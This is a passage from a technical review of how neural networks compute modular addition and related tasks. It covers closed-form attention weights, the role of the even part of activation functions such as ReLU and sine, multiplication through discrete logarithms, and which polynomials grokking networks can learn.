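The weights are simple if the embedding already contains the circle (cos ωx, sin ωx). The key is then the embedding itself. The first head's query reverses the sign of the second coordinate, and the second head's query swaps the two coordinates.

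### What self-attention and softmax add

A standard transformer differs from this design in two ways, and each brings back the unwanted terms.

In self-attention, every token supplies a query, a key and a value, and each query meets all the keys, including the one from its own token. The query from y therefore also produces the score cos(2ωy). If both tokens have the same value vectors, the output at y's position is

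cos(ω(x + y − j)) + cos(ω(2y − j))

and, summed over the frequencies, the candidate 2y ties with the right answer. Adding the outputs at both positions breaks the tie, but the result is 2 cos(ω(x + y − j)) + cos(ω(2x − j)) + cos(ω(2y − j)), which has the same half-height peaks as the network with averaged embeddings. To avoid them, the layer has to treat the two positions differently, for example by setting the value vector at the second position to zero.

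Applying softmax to the attention scores undoes this remedy. The weight on x then depends on the difference between the two scores, cos(ω(x + y)) − cos(2ωy), so 2y still affects the output even though y's value vector is zero. Blocking y's attention to itself does not help either if x is the only token left, because the weight on x is then 1 whatever its score.

Adding a third token as a reference solves the problem. Its key is zero, its value vector is the negative of x's, and y cannot attend to itself. If the score of x is s, the attention weights on x and the reference token are e^s/(e^s + 1) and 1/(e^s + 1). The head multiplies x's value vector by their difference, which is tanh(s/2). For small s this is approximately s/2, so small scores and large value vectors reproduce the multiplying design as closely as desired.

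The answers can be right even without that limit. When the attention scores range from −1 to 1, as they do with the queries and keys above, the distortion moves the peak of each wave by at most about 1.2 degrees. For p = 97, neighbouring candidates are 3.7 degrees apart, so the right one still scores highest on every wave for every pair.

### Published formulas and trained attention

Published closed-form attention weights for modular addition are hard to find. The closest example is a scheme in *Partial Answer of How Transformers Learn Automata* (2025). It embeds the inputs in the Fourier basis, uses identity maps for queries, keys and values, multiplies the embeddings frequency by frequency, and applies the inverse Fourier transform. This is the same algebra as that of the multiplying heads, written in complex form. But the scheme replaces the dot product and softmax with the frequency-by-frequency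 product, so its maps are not weights for an ordinary attention layer.

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with 160 heads to add four numbers modulo 31, then plotted the matrix that combines each head's query and key weights. The plots look like two-dimensional cosine waves. The score cos(ω(x + y)) is also such a wave when plotted against x and y, though Li and colleagues describe a superposition of different frequencies. Their proofs cover only the network with one hidden layer, so they observed the pattern in the attention weights but did not prove it.

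Researchers also disagree about whether trained attention multiplies at all. Nanda and colleagues found that degree-2 polynomials in the sines and cosines of a single frequency fit their attention heads well, and such polynomials can include products of the two inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a product can arise even if the attention scores contain no sum of angles, with the attention weights supplying one factor and the value vectors the other.

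Zhong and colleagues inferred multiplication from the outputs of a transformer with ordinary attention, because its accuracy did not depend on x − y after they reduced its embedding to one circle. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) instead examined the inputs to the hidden layer, including those in the models Zhong's group had released. For neurons of one frequency, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as sums of two points on a circle do. Angle addition would have put them on the circle itself. They found this disc with both constant and trainable attention, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

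Their measurement is more direct, because a product formed by attention would have to show up in the hidden layer's inputs. The measurement alone does not explain why the accuracy in the earlier experiment was independent of x − y. Trainable attention does not guarantee multiplication, even by the criteria of Zhong and colleagues. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, they obtained a model with ordinary attention that they classified as a Pizza.

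## ReLU, sine and other activation functions

The formulas so far rely on the square activation, which turns a sum of cosines into products by algebra. Most trained networks use ReLU or another function for which this algebra does not work. The same cosine weights still solve the task with many of these functions, and a Fourier series shows which ones.

### Which part of the activation counts

With shared input weights, a neuron of frequency k and input phase φ receives R cos θ, where

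R = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) and θ = ω(x + y)/2 + φ

and ω = 2πk/p as before. For any σ, the activation σ(R cos θ) repeats after a full turn of θ and is the same for θ and −θ. It is therefore a sum of cosines, called harmonics:

σ(R cos θ) = c₀ + c₁ cos θ + c₂ cos 2θ + c₃ cos 3θ + …

The coefficients depend on σ and R. The neuron multiplies this sum by its output weight for candidate j. If the phases are aligned, that weight is cos(ωj + 2φ), or cos(2θ − ω(x + y − j)) in terms of θ.

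Now take the average over many neurons whose phases φ are spread evenly around the circle. For fixed x, y and j, the angle θ then also runs evenly around the circle, and the product of two different harmonics averages to zero. Only c₂ cos 2θ matches the output weight, so the average contribution of a neuron is

½ c₂ cos(ω(x + y − j))

On average, then, a neuron passes on only the part of its activation that oscillates at 2θ. The angle has to double because θ contains only half of ω(x + y).

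An odd function, one with σ(−z) = −σ(z), has no second harmonic. Half a turn of θ reverses the sign of cos θ, and therefore of the activation, but leaves cos 2θ unchanged, so the contributions from opposite sides of the circle cancel. Every function is the sum of an odd part and an even part, ½(σ(z) + σ(−z)), and only the even part contributes to the signal. For the square, c₂ = R²/2, which reproduces the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) found earlier. For z³ the signal is zero, because cos³ θ = ¾ cos θ + ¼ cos 3θ. (This holds for two summands; for S summands the matching power is z^S.)

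### The signal from ReLU

ReLU is half odd and half even: ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. The second harmonic comes from the series

|cos θ| = 2/π + (4/(3π)) cos 2θ − (4/(15π)) cos 4θ + …

This gives c₂ = 2|R|/(3π), so the average signal is

(2/(3π)) · |cos(ω(x − y)/2)| · cos(ω(x + y − j))

With ReLU, the signal still has a factor that depends on x − y, but the factor is not squared. For a pair with a cosine of 0.1, ReLU reduces the signal to a tenth of its maximum, while the squared activation reduces it to a hundredth.

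The spurious peaks at 2x and 2y are lower as well. Applying the same series to |cos(ω(x − y)/2)| and summing over all frequencies shows that they are one third as high as the peak at the right answer, compared with one half for the square. There are also slight dips, for example at 3x − y and 3y − x. For σ(z) = |z|^q, the ratio of the spurious peaks to the correct one is q/(q + 2), apart from corrections that are tiny when p is large, so higher powers separate the candidates less well.

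With a square activation, three evenly spaced phases exactly cancel all the unwanted waves except those at 2x and 2y. ReLU has infinitely many harmonics, so any finite number of evenly spaced phases leaves some uncancelled. For a single frequency, the remaining harmonics only shift the peak slightly. With five neurons at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, the shift is at most 0.0265 radians. The answer is correct if the shift is less than half the distance between neighbouring candidates, which is 0.0324 radians for p = 97 and 0.0278 radians for p = 113. Five ReLU neurons therefore compute the whole table correctly for both moduli. Seven neurons reduce the largest shift to about 0.009 radians.

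### Swapping the activation of a trained network

He and colleagues tested whether a trained network depends on the even part. They took their trained network of 512 ReLU neurons for p = 23 and replaced ReLU with other functions, without any further training. The table sets their results beside the signal that the rule above predicts for weights of amplitude 1, with c short for |cos(ω(x − y)/2)|:

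| Function at test time | Predicted signal | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.21c | 100% | 1.194 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Absolute value | 0.42c | 100% | 0.000 |
| z² | c² | 100% | 0.000 |
| z⁴ | 4c⁴ | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| z⁸ | 56c⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
| e^z | c²/2 + c⁴/6 + … | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| log(1 + e^(2z)) | c²/2 − c⁴/3 + … | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| z | 0 | 4.1% | 4.246 |
| z³ | 0 | 3.6% | 3.891 |

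Guessing at random among 23 candidates would be right 4.3% of the time, and giving them all equal probability would produce a loss of 3.14. With either of the two odd functions, the network is no more accurate than guessing, and its loss is above 3.14. ReLU is half the sum of the identity and the absolute value, and of those two, only the absolute value preserves the network's answers.

The losses for the even powers also rise in the expected order. With z⁸, the spurious peaks are four fifths as high as the correct one, so the correct answer has a smaller relative lead. The overall size of the scores also changes with the power, so the peaks may not explain the whole increase in loss.

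### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

An average over evenly spread phases is an integral divided by 2π, and a layer with a finite number of neurons approximates that integral by a sum. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used this idea to explain the hidden layer of a transformer with constant attention. Their integral, in the notation used here, is

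∫ ReLU(cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)) cos(ωj + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(x + y − j)), with φ from −π to π

It agrees with the signal above, which is 1/(3π) for R = 1, or ⅔ after multiplying by 2π. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle under the curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width.

Their main model had p = 59, 512 neurons and four main frequencies. For the even half of ReLU, the sum over the neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved upper limits of 48% to 70% on this error without trying every input. For frequency 12, which had about 116 neurons, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. These phases were only slightly more evenly spaced than random points on a circle, for which the two figures would be about equal. But random phases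 with equal weights would leave an error of roughly 25% with that many neurons, so training must have adjusted the phases and weights to one another.

The result held in more than one model. Yip and colleagues examined 151 training runs with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output weights. Those 100 models had a total of 358 main frequencies, and the errors were below 10% for 295 of them.

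The odd half of ReLU turned out to have a use as well. About 84% of the neurons had a second, smaller component in their input weights, at twice the main frequency and with phase 2φ + π. The linear half of ReLU passes this component on unchanged. It already oscillates at the doubled angle, so it matches the output weight and contributes a positive multiple of

−cos(ω(2x − j)) − cos(ω(2y − j))

Zhong and colleagues found the same correction for the spurious peaks in the second circles of their model. The rule about even parts applies to weights with a single frequency, and these neurons depart from it slightly.

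This also explains why the formula with the factor |cos(ω(x − y)/2)|, which should describe a model with constant attention, accounted for only 86% of the variance in the scores, while the formula without the factor accounted for 98%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the absolute value, the figures were 99% with the factor and 85% without it. The even half produces the Pizza's scores, and the correction makes the total look more like the Clock's.

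### Random phases and the width they require

Separate input weights remove the factor in x − y for ReLU, as they do for the square. With input phases φ₁ and φ₂, R becomes 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2 + (φ₁ − φ₂)/2), which varies from neuron to neuron. The average of |R| is 4/π, so the average signal is

(4/(3π²)) · cos(ω(x + y − j))

 Every pair gets the same signal, about 0.135 times the useful wave.

Wang and colleagues derive this value in their Proposition 3 and use it to bound the risk of a wrong answer. Suppose that D neurons have independent random phases and any non-zero frequencies. For a given pair of inputs, the network then gives the right answer with a probability of at least

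1 − 2p · exp(−DΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p))

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For p = 97, the bound exceeds zero only above about 4.7 billion neurons, partly because it has to cover the case where all neurons have the same frequency.

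When neurons have different frequencies, the signal-to-noise ratio gives a more realistic estimate of how many are needed. A squared neuron has a signal of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of about 1. For a ReLU neuron, the figures are 0.135 and about 0.49, so a ReLU network needs roughly three times as many neurons to reach the same ratio. About half of this noise variance comes from the linear half of ReLU.

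Gromov measured accuracy against width for the cosine formula with several activation functions. The network had to be wider with ReLU than with the square to reach 100% accuracy, as the estimate suggests. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also reached 100%, but only at very large width. Gromov had no analytic proof that the formula works for these other functions.

Small inputs are a likely reason for GELU's poor performance. Gromov's network divides each neuron's input by √(2p), which is 13.9 for p = 97, so the result never exceeds 0.14. The division doesn't matter for ReLU or the square, because it only scales their outputs by a constant factor. But GELU is close to z/2 + 0.4z² near zero, and at z = 0.14 the linear term, which adds only noise, is about nine times as large as the quadratic term. By the same estimate as before, GELU would then need about 150 times as many neurons as the square.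 Without the division, its average signal would be 0.133, almost the same as ReLU's.

### Training with odd and mixed activations

The even part also matters when a network has to learn its weights. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained networks with the mixed activation z + az² on 80% of the table for p = 27. The networks generalised sooner as a increased from 0.1 to 5. The odd functions z³ and z² · sign(z) did not lead to grokking. With z³, test accuracy rose and then fell, whereas with |z³| it rose to its maximum and stayed there.

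Salah and Yevick conclude that rapid grokking requires an even activation function. Their results support a weaker condition, because z + az² is not even and still works. A network with parameter a computes the same outputs as one with a = 1 whose input weights are multiplied by a and whose output weights are divided by a. Changing a is therefore equivalent to changing the relative scale of the two layers at the start of training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the function's shape.

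Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons. Networks with a linear activation could hardly fit even the training data, and networks with tanh, an odd function, generalised poorly. Networks with square or ReLU activations generalised well with a suitable amount of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training.

These failures do not mean that an odd activation makes the task impossible. Adding a constant b/2 to every input weight adds b to the number that the neuron receives, and

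(z + b)³ − (z − b)³ = 6bz² + 2b³

Two cubic neurons with opposite output weights can thus replace one squared neuron. The constant 2b³ cancels between neurons with balanced phases. Exact weights for z³ exist, but training in Salah and Yevick's experiment did not find a solution that generalised. Among the odd functions tested, only the identity cannot work with any choice of weights.

### Two sine neurons are enough

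Sine is odd too, so it would fail with the cosine formula. With different weights, it gives the smallest network of all. Sine is itself periodic, so the input weights no longer have to be waves and can simply be proportional to the integers:

| | u[x] | v[y] | w[j] |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | ωx | ωy | sin ωj |
| Second neuron | ωx + π/4 | ωy + π/4 | cos ωj |

The first neuron computes sin(ω(x + y)). The second receives an extra π/2, which turns the sine into a cosine, so it computes cos(ω(x + y)). The output weights combine the two in the same way as the value vectors of the two attention heads did, so the score of candidate j is

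cos(ω(x + y − j))

This is exactly the useful wave, with no extra terms. When x + y passes p, the angle passes a full turn and the sine repeats automatically. For p = 5, k = 1, x = 3 and y = 4, the scores for j = 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, with the highest at j = 2.

One neuron is not enough for p ≥ 3, because it only scales a fixed vector w, so at most two candidates can ever win. Two neurons give a margin of only 1 − cos(2π/p), the same as any network with one frequency. Using two neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, p − 1 in total, produces the clean indicator up to scale and a constant. No choice of weights can do this with fewer neurons, and the known designs for the square activation use more.

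The input weights of these neurons are straight ramps, and the Fourier transform of a ramp is spread over all frequencies. A search for neurons whose input weights have a single sharp Fourier peak would miss this solution, even though the network computes with one wave.

### Width and sample bounds for sine networks

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two sine neurons suffice for sums of any fixed number m of integers. If the neurons have bias terms, the same two work for every m. For networks without biases, they construct one with (p − 1)/2 sine neurons, for odd p, that is correct on at least a fraction 1 − 1/p of inputs at every length. An exception of this size is natural for a network of sines alone, because if the input weights are multiples of the integers and the sum is 0 modulo p, every sine is zero and all the candidate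 answers tie.

For ReLU, they prove that a network without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons. This grows with m, but for m = 2 it is negative and so rules nothing out. In fact four ReLU neurons can add two numbers for any p if their input weights are ramps. Let t = x + y. Suitable constants in the input weights make the neurons compute t, ReLU(t − p + 1), ReLU(t − p) and the constant 1. The second minus the third is 1 if t is at least p and 0 otherwise, so

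r = t − p · (ReLU(t − p + 1) − ReLU(t − p))

is the right answer. The output weights then give candidate j the score 2rj − j², which is highest at j = r and has a margin of 1. This network adds the numbers and subtracts p when necessary, as a person would, and contains no waves at all. The ReLU network that He and colleagues trained had cosine weights instead.

Huang and Li also bound the number of training examples needed. If a sine network of fixed width fits all n of its training examples, its error rate on new inputs is at most of order √(p/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed thus grows roughly in proportion to p, while the full table for two numbers has p² entries. They prove a matching lower bound for training methods that treat all the answer labels alike, including Adam and gradient descent with the usual random initialisation of the output layer. The upper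 bound relies on bounded integer inputs. On unbounded integers, a single sine with an adjustable frequency can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so fitting the training data would not guarantee a low error rate on new inputs.

For two numbers, this theorem gives sine no advantage over ReLU. The general bound for a network of width d is of order dp examples for both functions, and a ReLU network can also solve the two-number task at a fixed width. Sine gains a theoretical advantage when m is large, because ReLU then needs more neurons. A second bound, for wide sine networks with a large margin, does not depend on the width. But it limits the error rate to order p/√n, which is informative only when n is larger than p², the size of the whole two-number table.

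In experiments, sine networks reached a given accuracy at much smaller widths than ReLU networks trained on the same data. When trained on sums of 2 to 19 numbers and tested on sums of up to 811 numbers, the sine networks kept near-perfect accuracy once they had enough data, while the ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy. A one-layer transformer also needed fewer training examples with sine in its hidden layer than with ReLU or GELU.

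## Multiplication, longer sums and polynomials

The formulas for x + y also solve many other tasks, because nothing in the derivation requires the entry u[x] to be the cosine at x itself. To compute f₁(x) + f₂(y) modulo p, where f₁ and f₂ are any functions on the integers modulo p, it is enough to relabel the input weights:

u[x] = cos(2πk f₁(x)/p + φ₁)

v[y] = cos(2πk f₂(y)/p + φ₂)

The output weights stay the same. Gromov notes that the proof for addition holds without other changes when f₁(x) replaces x and f₂(y) replaces y. For x² + y², for example, u[x] is cos(2πkx²/p + φ₁), and six balanced neurons per frequency still produce a clean indicator function. Squaring doesn't need an inverse, because two inputs with the same square get the same weight.

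### Relabelled outputs and square roots

A task of the form F(f₁(x) + f₂(y)) needs different output weights as well. If F is invertible, candidate j is correct exactly when f₁(x) + f₂(y) equals F⁻¹(j), so the output weights become

w[j] = cos(2πk F⁻¹(j)/p + φ₃)

Raising to the power n is invertible modulo p if n and p − 1 share no factor greater than 1. For p = 97, this formula therefore solves (x + y)⁵ but not (x + y)².

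For (x + y)², every non-zero square has two roots, r and p − r, but the formula can include only one root per candidate. When x + y equals the other root, no candidate's wave peaks at that value. Each value of x + y occurs for equally many pairs, so the formula is right for a fraction (p + 1)/(2p) of the table. That is 50.5% for p = 97, and Gromov reports about 51%.

The network itself can do better. If w[j] is the sum of the waves for all the roots of j, the score of j is the sum of the scores that those roots would have had as candidates for x + y. With p = 5, x = 3 and y = 4, the six-neuron design gives the sums 0 to 4 the scores −1.5, −1.5, 6, −1.5 and −1.5. The correct square is 2² = 4:

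| Candidate | Roots | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 and 4 | −3 |
| 2 | none | 0 |
| 3 | none | 0 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 4.5 |

The same remedy works for any F that is not constant. If the correct candidate has r roots, it scores 3(p − r)/2, which is positive, and no other candidate scores above zero. Gromov's network, trained on (x + y)², learned something similar. Its scores have peaks for both roots, while those from the formula have peaks for only one.

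### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Gromov's 2023 paper gave no formula for multiplication, although the network learned the task. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) supplied one. It uses the fact that, for a prime p, the powers of a suitable number g, called a generator, include every non-zero integer modulo p. Multiplying two powers of g adds their exponents, and the sum can be taken modulo p − 1 because g^(p−1) = 1 modulo p.

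For p = 7, the number 3 is a generator, and its powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 modulo 7. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵ modulo 7, their product is 3⁹. The exponent 9 is 3 modulo 6, so the product is 3³ = 27, which is 6 modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 20 is also 6 modulo 7.

Write log x for the exponent of x, its discrete logarithm. The weights for the non-zero numbers are then

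u[x] = cos(2πk log x/(p − 1) + φ₁)

v[y] = cos(2πk log y/(p − 1) + φ₂)

w[j] = cos(2πk log j/(p − 1) + φ₃)

with φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ as before. These are the addition weights for the modulus p − 1 in a different order. For x^a · y^b, the exponents in the input weights become a · log x and b · log y. Six balanced neurons with k = 1 give these scores for 4 times 5 modulo 7:

| Candidate j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
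|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log j | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Score | −3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

Zero is not a power of g, so it has no logarithm. Doshi, He and colleagues give zero its own neuron, with an input weight of 1 for x = 0 and for y = 0 and an output weight of 1 for candidate 0. All its other weights are zero, and the remaining neurons have zero weights in these three places. If just one input is zero, the cosine neurons still receive the other input, but their waves cancel approximately when the phases are random and exactly when they are balanced. Seven neurons are therefore enough to compute the whole multiplication table correctly for any prime from 5 upwards.

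The printed formula scales the cosine weights by (2/(N − 1))^(−1/3) for N neurons, but according to the paper's derivation, the exponent should be +1/3. With random phases, this misprint would affect how the network handles zero, because the leftover noise from the cosine neurons would overwhelm the signal from the single neuron that detects zero.

The modulus p − 1 is even, so a clean indicator also needs the alternating wave of frequency (p − 1)/2. Squares have even exponents, so this wave is 1 for squares and −1 for all other non-zero numbers.

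### What networks trained on multiplication learn

Doshi, He and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons with squared activation on half the multiplication table modulo p = 97. It memorised the training pairs first and generalised later. After they sorted the weights by exponent, most neurons were each close to a single frequency.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that transformers used all frequencies equally for multiplication but only a few for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) traced this apparent difference to the order of the numbers in the Fourier analysis. He trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the products modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 hidden neurons had more than 85% of its Fourier energy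 at one frequency. With the numbers ordered by exponent, 496 neurons did, and the embedding's only main frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 is the alternating wave that separates squares from non-squares.

A wave in the exponents must have a dense spectrum in the usual order, because its complex form has the same amplitude at every non-zero ordinary frequency, a classical property of Gauss sums. The definitions used by Doshi, He and colleagues show that they rearranged the weights before applying the transform, although Nguyen says that they also used the wrong order. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of the random seeds he tried for p = 113.

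### Sums of more than two numbers

To add S numbers, each neuron needs S input weight vectors and the activation z^S. Let α₁ to α_S be the angles of the inputs, and let the output phase be the sum of all the input phases. The neuron raises cos α₁ + … + cos α_S to the power S, and one term of the expansion carries the answer, the one that contains every cosine exactly once:

S! · cos α₁ · cos α₂ · … · cos α_S

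The factor S! counts the orders in which the S brackets can each supply a different cosine. A lower power has no such term. The product of S cosines contains cos(α₁ + … + α_S) with amplitude 1/2^(S−1), and multiplying by the output weight halves this again. The useful wave is therefore

(S!/2^S) · cos(2πk(x₁ + … + x_S − j)/p)

For S = 2 the amplitude is the usual ½. If the sum has coefficients, as in 2x₁ + 5x₂, relabelling absorbs them into the input weights.

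As before, random phases turn the other terms into noise, which grows much faster with S than the signal does. For independent phases, its size follows from the average of (cos α₁ + … + cos α_S)^(2S):

| Numbers added | Signal per neuron | Noise per neuron | Neurons for a signal five times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.8 | about 630 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 19 | about 4,100 |
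| 5 | 3.75 | 125 | about 28,000 |

Each additional number multiplies the required width by six or seven. When Doshi, He and colleagues tested the formula at p = 23, they observed that the required width grew exponentially. They attribute this to the number of unwanted terms, which also grows exponentially.

Choosing the phases greatly reduces the number of neurons needed. For two numbers, a pair of squared neurons with opposite output weights produced a pure product of cosines. For S numbers, a group of 2^(S−1) neurons does the same, with one neuron for each way of reversing the signs of the inputs after the first. Each neuron's output weight has the sign of the product of its input signs. Within a group, all S inputs have the same phase, apart from these reversals. Using S + 1 groups, with phases spaced evenly over half a circle, cancels the remaining unwanted waves. This takes (S + 1) ·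 2^(S−1) neurons per frequency, which is 6 for two numbers, 16 for three and 40 for four. The number still grows exponentially with S, whereas two sine neurons are enough for sums of any fixed length.

Doshi, He and colleagues also trained a network of 5,000 neurons on sums of four numbers with p = 11, using half of the 14,641 possible combinations. By the estimate above, random phases at that width would give a signal about 5.5 times the noise. The network fitted its training data, generalised later, and ended up with periodic weights. The researchers measured this periodicity with the inverse participation ratio, which is high when a neuron's weights are concentrated on one frequency and low when they are spread over many. This ratio rose steadily throughout training. Li and colleagues extended the theory of margins to sums of many numbers, and also found that one-layer transformers could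 still learn sums of five.

### Networks for arbitrary polynomials

With multiplication and long sums available, a person can write down weights for a polynomial such as 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³. Doshi, He and colleagues build the network in three stages:

1. A separate multiplication network computes each product of powers, here x⁴y, x²y² and xy³.
2. A softmax sharpens the scores of each of these networks. It first multiplies them by about 100, so that the result is almost a one-hot vector.
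3. An addition network takes these vectors as its inputs and adds them up, with the coefficients 2, 1 and 3 in its input weights.

The paper tests three polynomials with three terms each, for both p = 97 and p = 23, using 500 neurons for each product and 2,000 for the sum. All six networks gave the right answer for every entry in the table, although the paper reports that ordinary training does not learn any of these polynomials. The scores were far from exact. For p = 97, the mean squared error was about 0.0077, compared with 0.0103 for a network that outputs only zeros. But the error is spread over 97 candidates, about 0.09 each, so the correct one still has the highest score, at around 1.

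For a prime modulus p, every p × p table of answers is the table of some polynomial, so the method covers them all in principle. It is practical only for polynomials with few terms, because the width of the addition network grows exponentially with the number of terms. For a polynomial with thousands of terms, memorising the table would take far fewer neurons. One ReLU neuron can detect a single pair (a, b) if its input weights are ½ at x = a and y = b and −½ everywhere else. With p = 97, 9,409 such neurons, one for each pair, can reproduce any table.

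### Which polynomials can training learn?

For the separate question of which polynomials gradient descent can learn from part of the table, Doshi, He and colleagues propose a dividing line. They conjecture that training reaches 100% test accuracy on tasks of the form

h(g₁(x) + g₂(y))

where g₁, g₂ and h are functions on the integers modulo p. They state this first for networks with one hidden layer, then more boldly for standard architectures in general, including transformers. Formally, they claim only that tasks of this form are learnable, but they present the form as a way to separate learnable polynomials from non-learnable ones. Multiplication fits if g₁ and g₂ are logarithms and h is the exponential, but only with zero set aside and the sum taken modulo p − 1 instead of p.

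To test the conjecture, they trained networks of 5,000 neurons on half the table for three polynomials of this form, then added a term that breaks it. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, and the three original polynomials reached 100% test accuracy for both moduli. The altered ones did not:

| Original polynomial | Added term | Test accuracy after the change, p = 97 | Test accuracy after the change, p = 23 |
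|---|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | + xy | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | − x² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | − y | 72.32% | 2.64% |

The 72.32% accuracy is an apparent exception, probably caused by repeated rows in the polynomial's table. Modulo 97, every non-zero cube has three cube roots. The polynomial depends on x only through x³, so each row with x ≠ 0 appears three times. With half the table as training data, there is a 75% chance that the answer to a held-out pair in one of these rows appears in the training data for at least one of the two matching rows. Modulo 23, every number has just one cube root, and the accuracy is only 2.64%.

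The best-known failure is x³ + xy² + y, which Power and colleagues first reported. Gromov found that neither transformers nor his own network generalised, even when trained on more than 90% of the table. His network's accuracy on the remaining entries never rose above 1%. Furuta and colleagues' transformer reached 18% when trained on 90% of the table for p = 97. Yet weights for this polynomial are easy to write down, because relabelling the inputs gives x³ and y, and only xy² requires a multiplication network.

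### How data and symmetry blur the line

Furuta and colleagues trained their transformer on many polynomials, using between 30% and 90% of the table. Even tasks of the learnable form sometimes failed when data were scarce. With 30% of the table, the transformer reached only 3.1% accuracy on 2x + y and 6.1% on xy + y, which equals (x + 1)y. It needed 50% of the table to learn either task. In a network with separate weights for each input, these tasks are just relabellings of x + y and xy. The transformer uses one embedding for both inputs, which may partly explain why they were harder for it to learn, although it learned x² + y from 30% of the table.

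The transformer learned some tasks outside the form when it had more data. It generalised on x² + xy + y² once it was trained on 80% of the table. With 90%, it also learned x³ + xy for p = 97, but not for p = 59 or p = 113. Training on several tasks at once also helped. When the training data included x² + y² and (x + y)² as well, 30% of each table was enough to improve generalisation on x² + xy + y². Adding (x + y)³ improved performance on x³ + xy² + y, but accuracy levelled off well below 100%.

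Partial success can come from symmetry alone. Swapping x and y does not change x² + xy + y², so a network that has learned only this fact can answer any held-out pair whose swapped version was in the training set. Its expected accuracy on held-out pairs would equal the share of the table used for training. With shares of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the transformer reached 34%, 47%, 56%, 65% and 74%. Gromov's network reached about 97% with 73% of the table, which a second symmetry could help explain, since reversing the signs of both inputs also leaves the answer unchanged. Together the two symmetries give each pair up to three partners, and the chance that training included at least one of three is 1 − 0.27³, or about 98%. Gromov concluded from the large gap between training and test loss that his network had not learned all the right features.

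### Newer tests of the conjecture

In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks of 256 neurons on 39 tasks modulo 97. The networks fitted the training data every time. On xy, x² + y, x + y² and x² + y², they generalised 3,700 to 7,500 steps later. All 39 tasks have the learnable form, so the results support the conjecture but cannot show what happens on tasks without that form.

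Most of their paper concerns a complex-valued network that fails for a different reason. With activation z^k and fixed inputs e^(2πix/p) and e^(2πiy/p), its output can contain only k + 1 particular waves, however many neurons it has. For small non-negative coefficients, it can compute mx + ny only if m + n = k, and it cannot even memorise the other tasks. This rule held in 584 of 585 runs. The networks that failed on the altered polynomials above did not have this limit, since they fitted all their training data.

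Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. A Latin square is a table in which every answer occurs once in each row and column, as in the addition table. They shuffled the rows, columns and answers of addition modulo 97 in ten random ways. One shuffled table, written as a polynomial, has 9,118 terms and degree 190. Networks still generalised in all 30 runs, with a median accuracy of 100% on held-out pairs. As controls, they built Latin squares from random matchings. These squares have equally dense polynomials but are not shuffled addition tables. In all 24 control runs, accuracy on held-out pairs stayed below 0.14%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

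The success on shuffled tables is expected, because one-hot inputs carry no information about the order of the numbers. But the comparison shows that neither the number of terms nor the degree explains which tasks are learnable.

Gu and colleagues also prove a theorem that extends from addition modulo p to every finite abelian group, meaning a finite set with an operation that, like addition, is associative and commutative and can be undone. Non-zero numbers under multiplication modulo p are one example. The theorem concerns networks that fit the training data by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights, an idealisation of the result of long training with weight decay. When the training data is any fixed fraction of the operation's table, the accuracy of even the worst such network tends to 1 as the group grows. By contrast, when the table is a uniformly random Latin square, the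 probability that a learning method's accuracy on unseen pairs stays above a fixed level tends to 0 as the square grows, whatever the method.

Commutativity is not necessary either. Nguyen cites other researchers' analyses of networks that had learned to compose permutations. Order matters in that task, so no relabelling turns it into addition. The form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)) is therefore too narrow to describe everything that networks can learn from part of a table. The theorems of Gu and colleagues also do not explain the failure on x³ + xy² + y, because its table is not a Latin square.

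## The set of all exact solutions and its algebra

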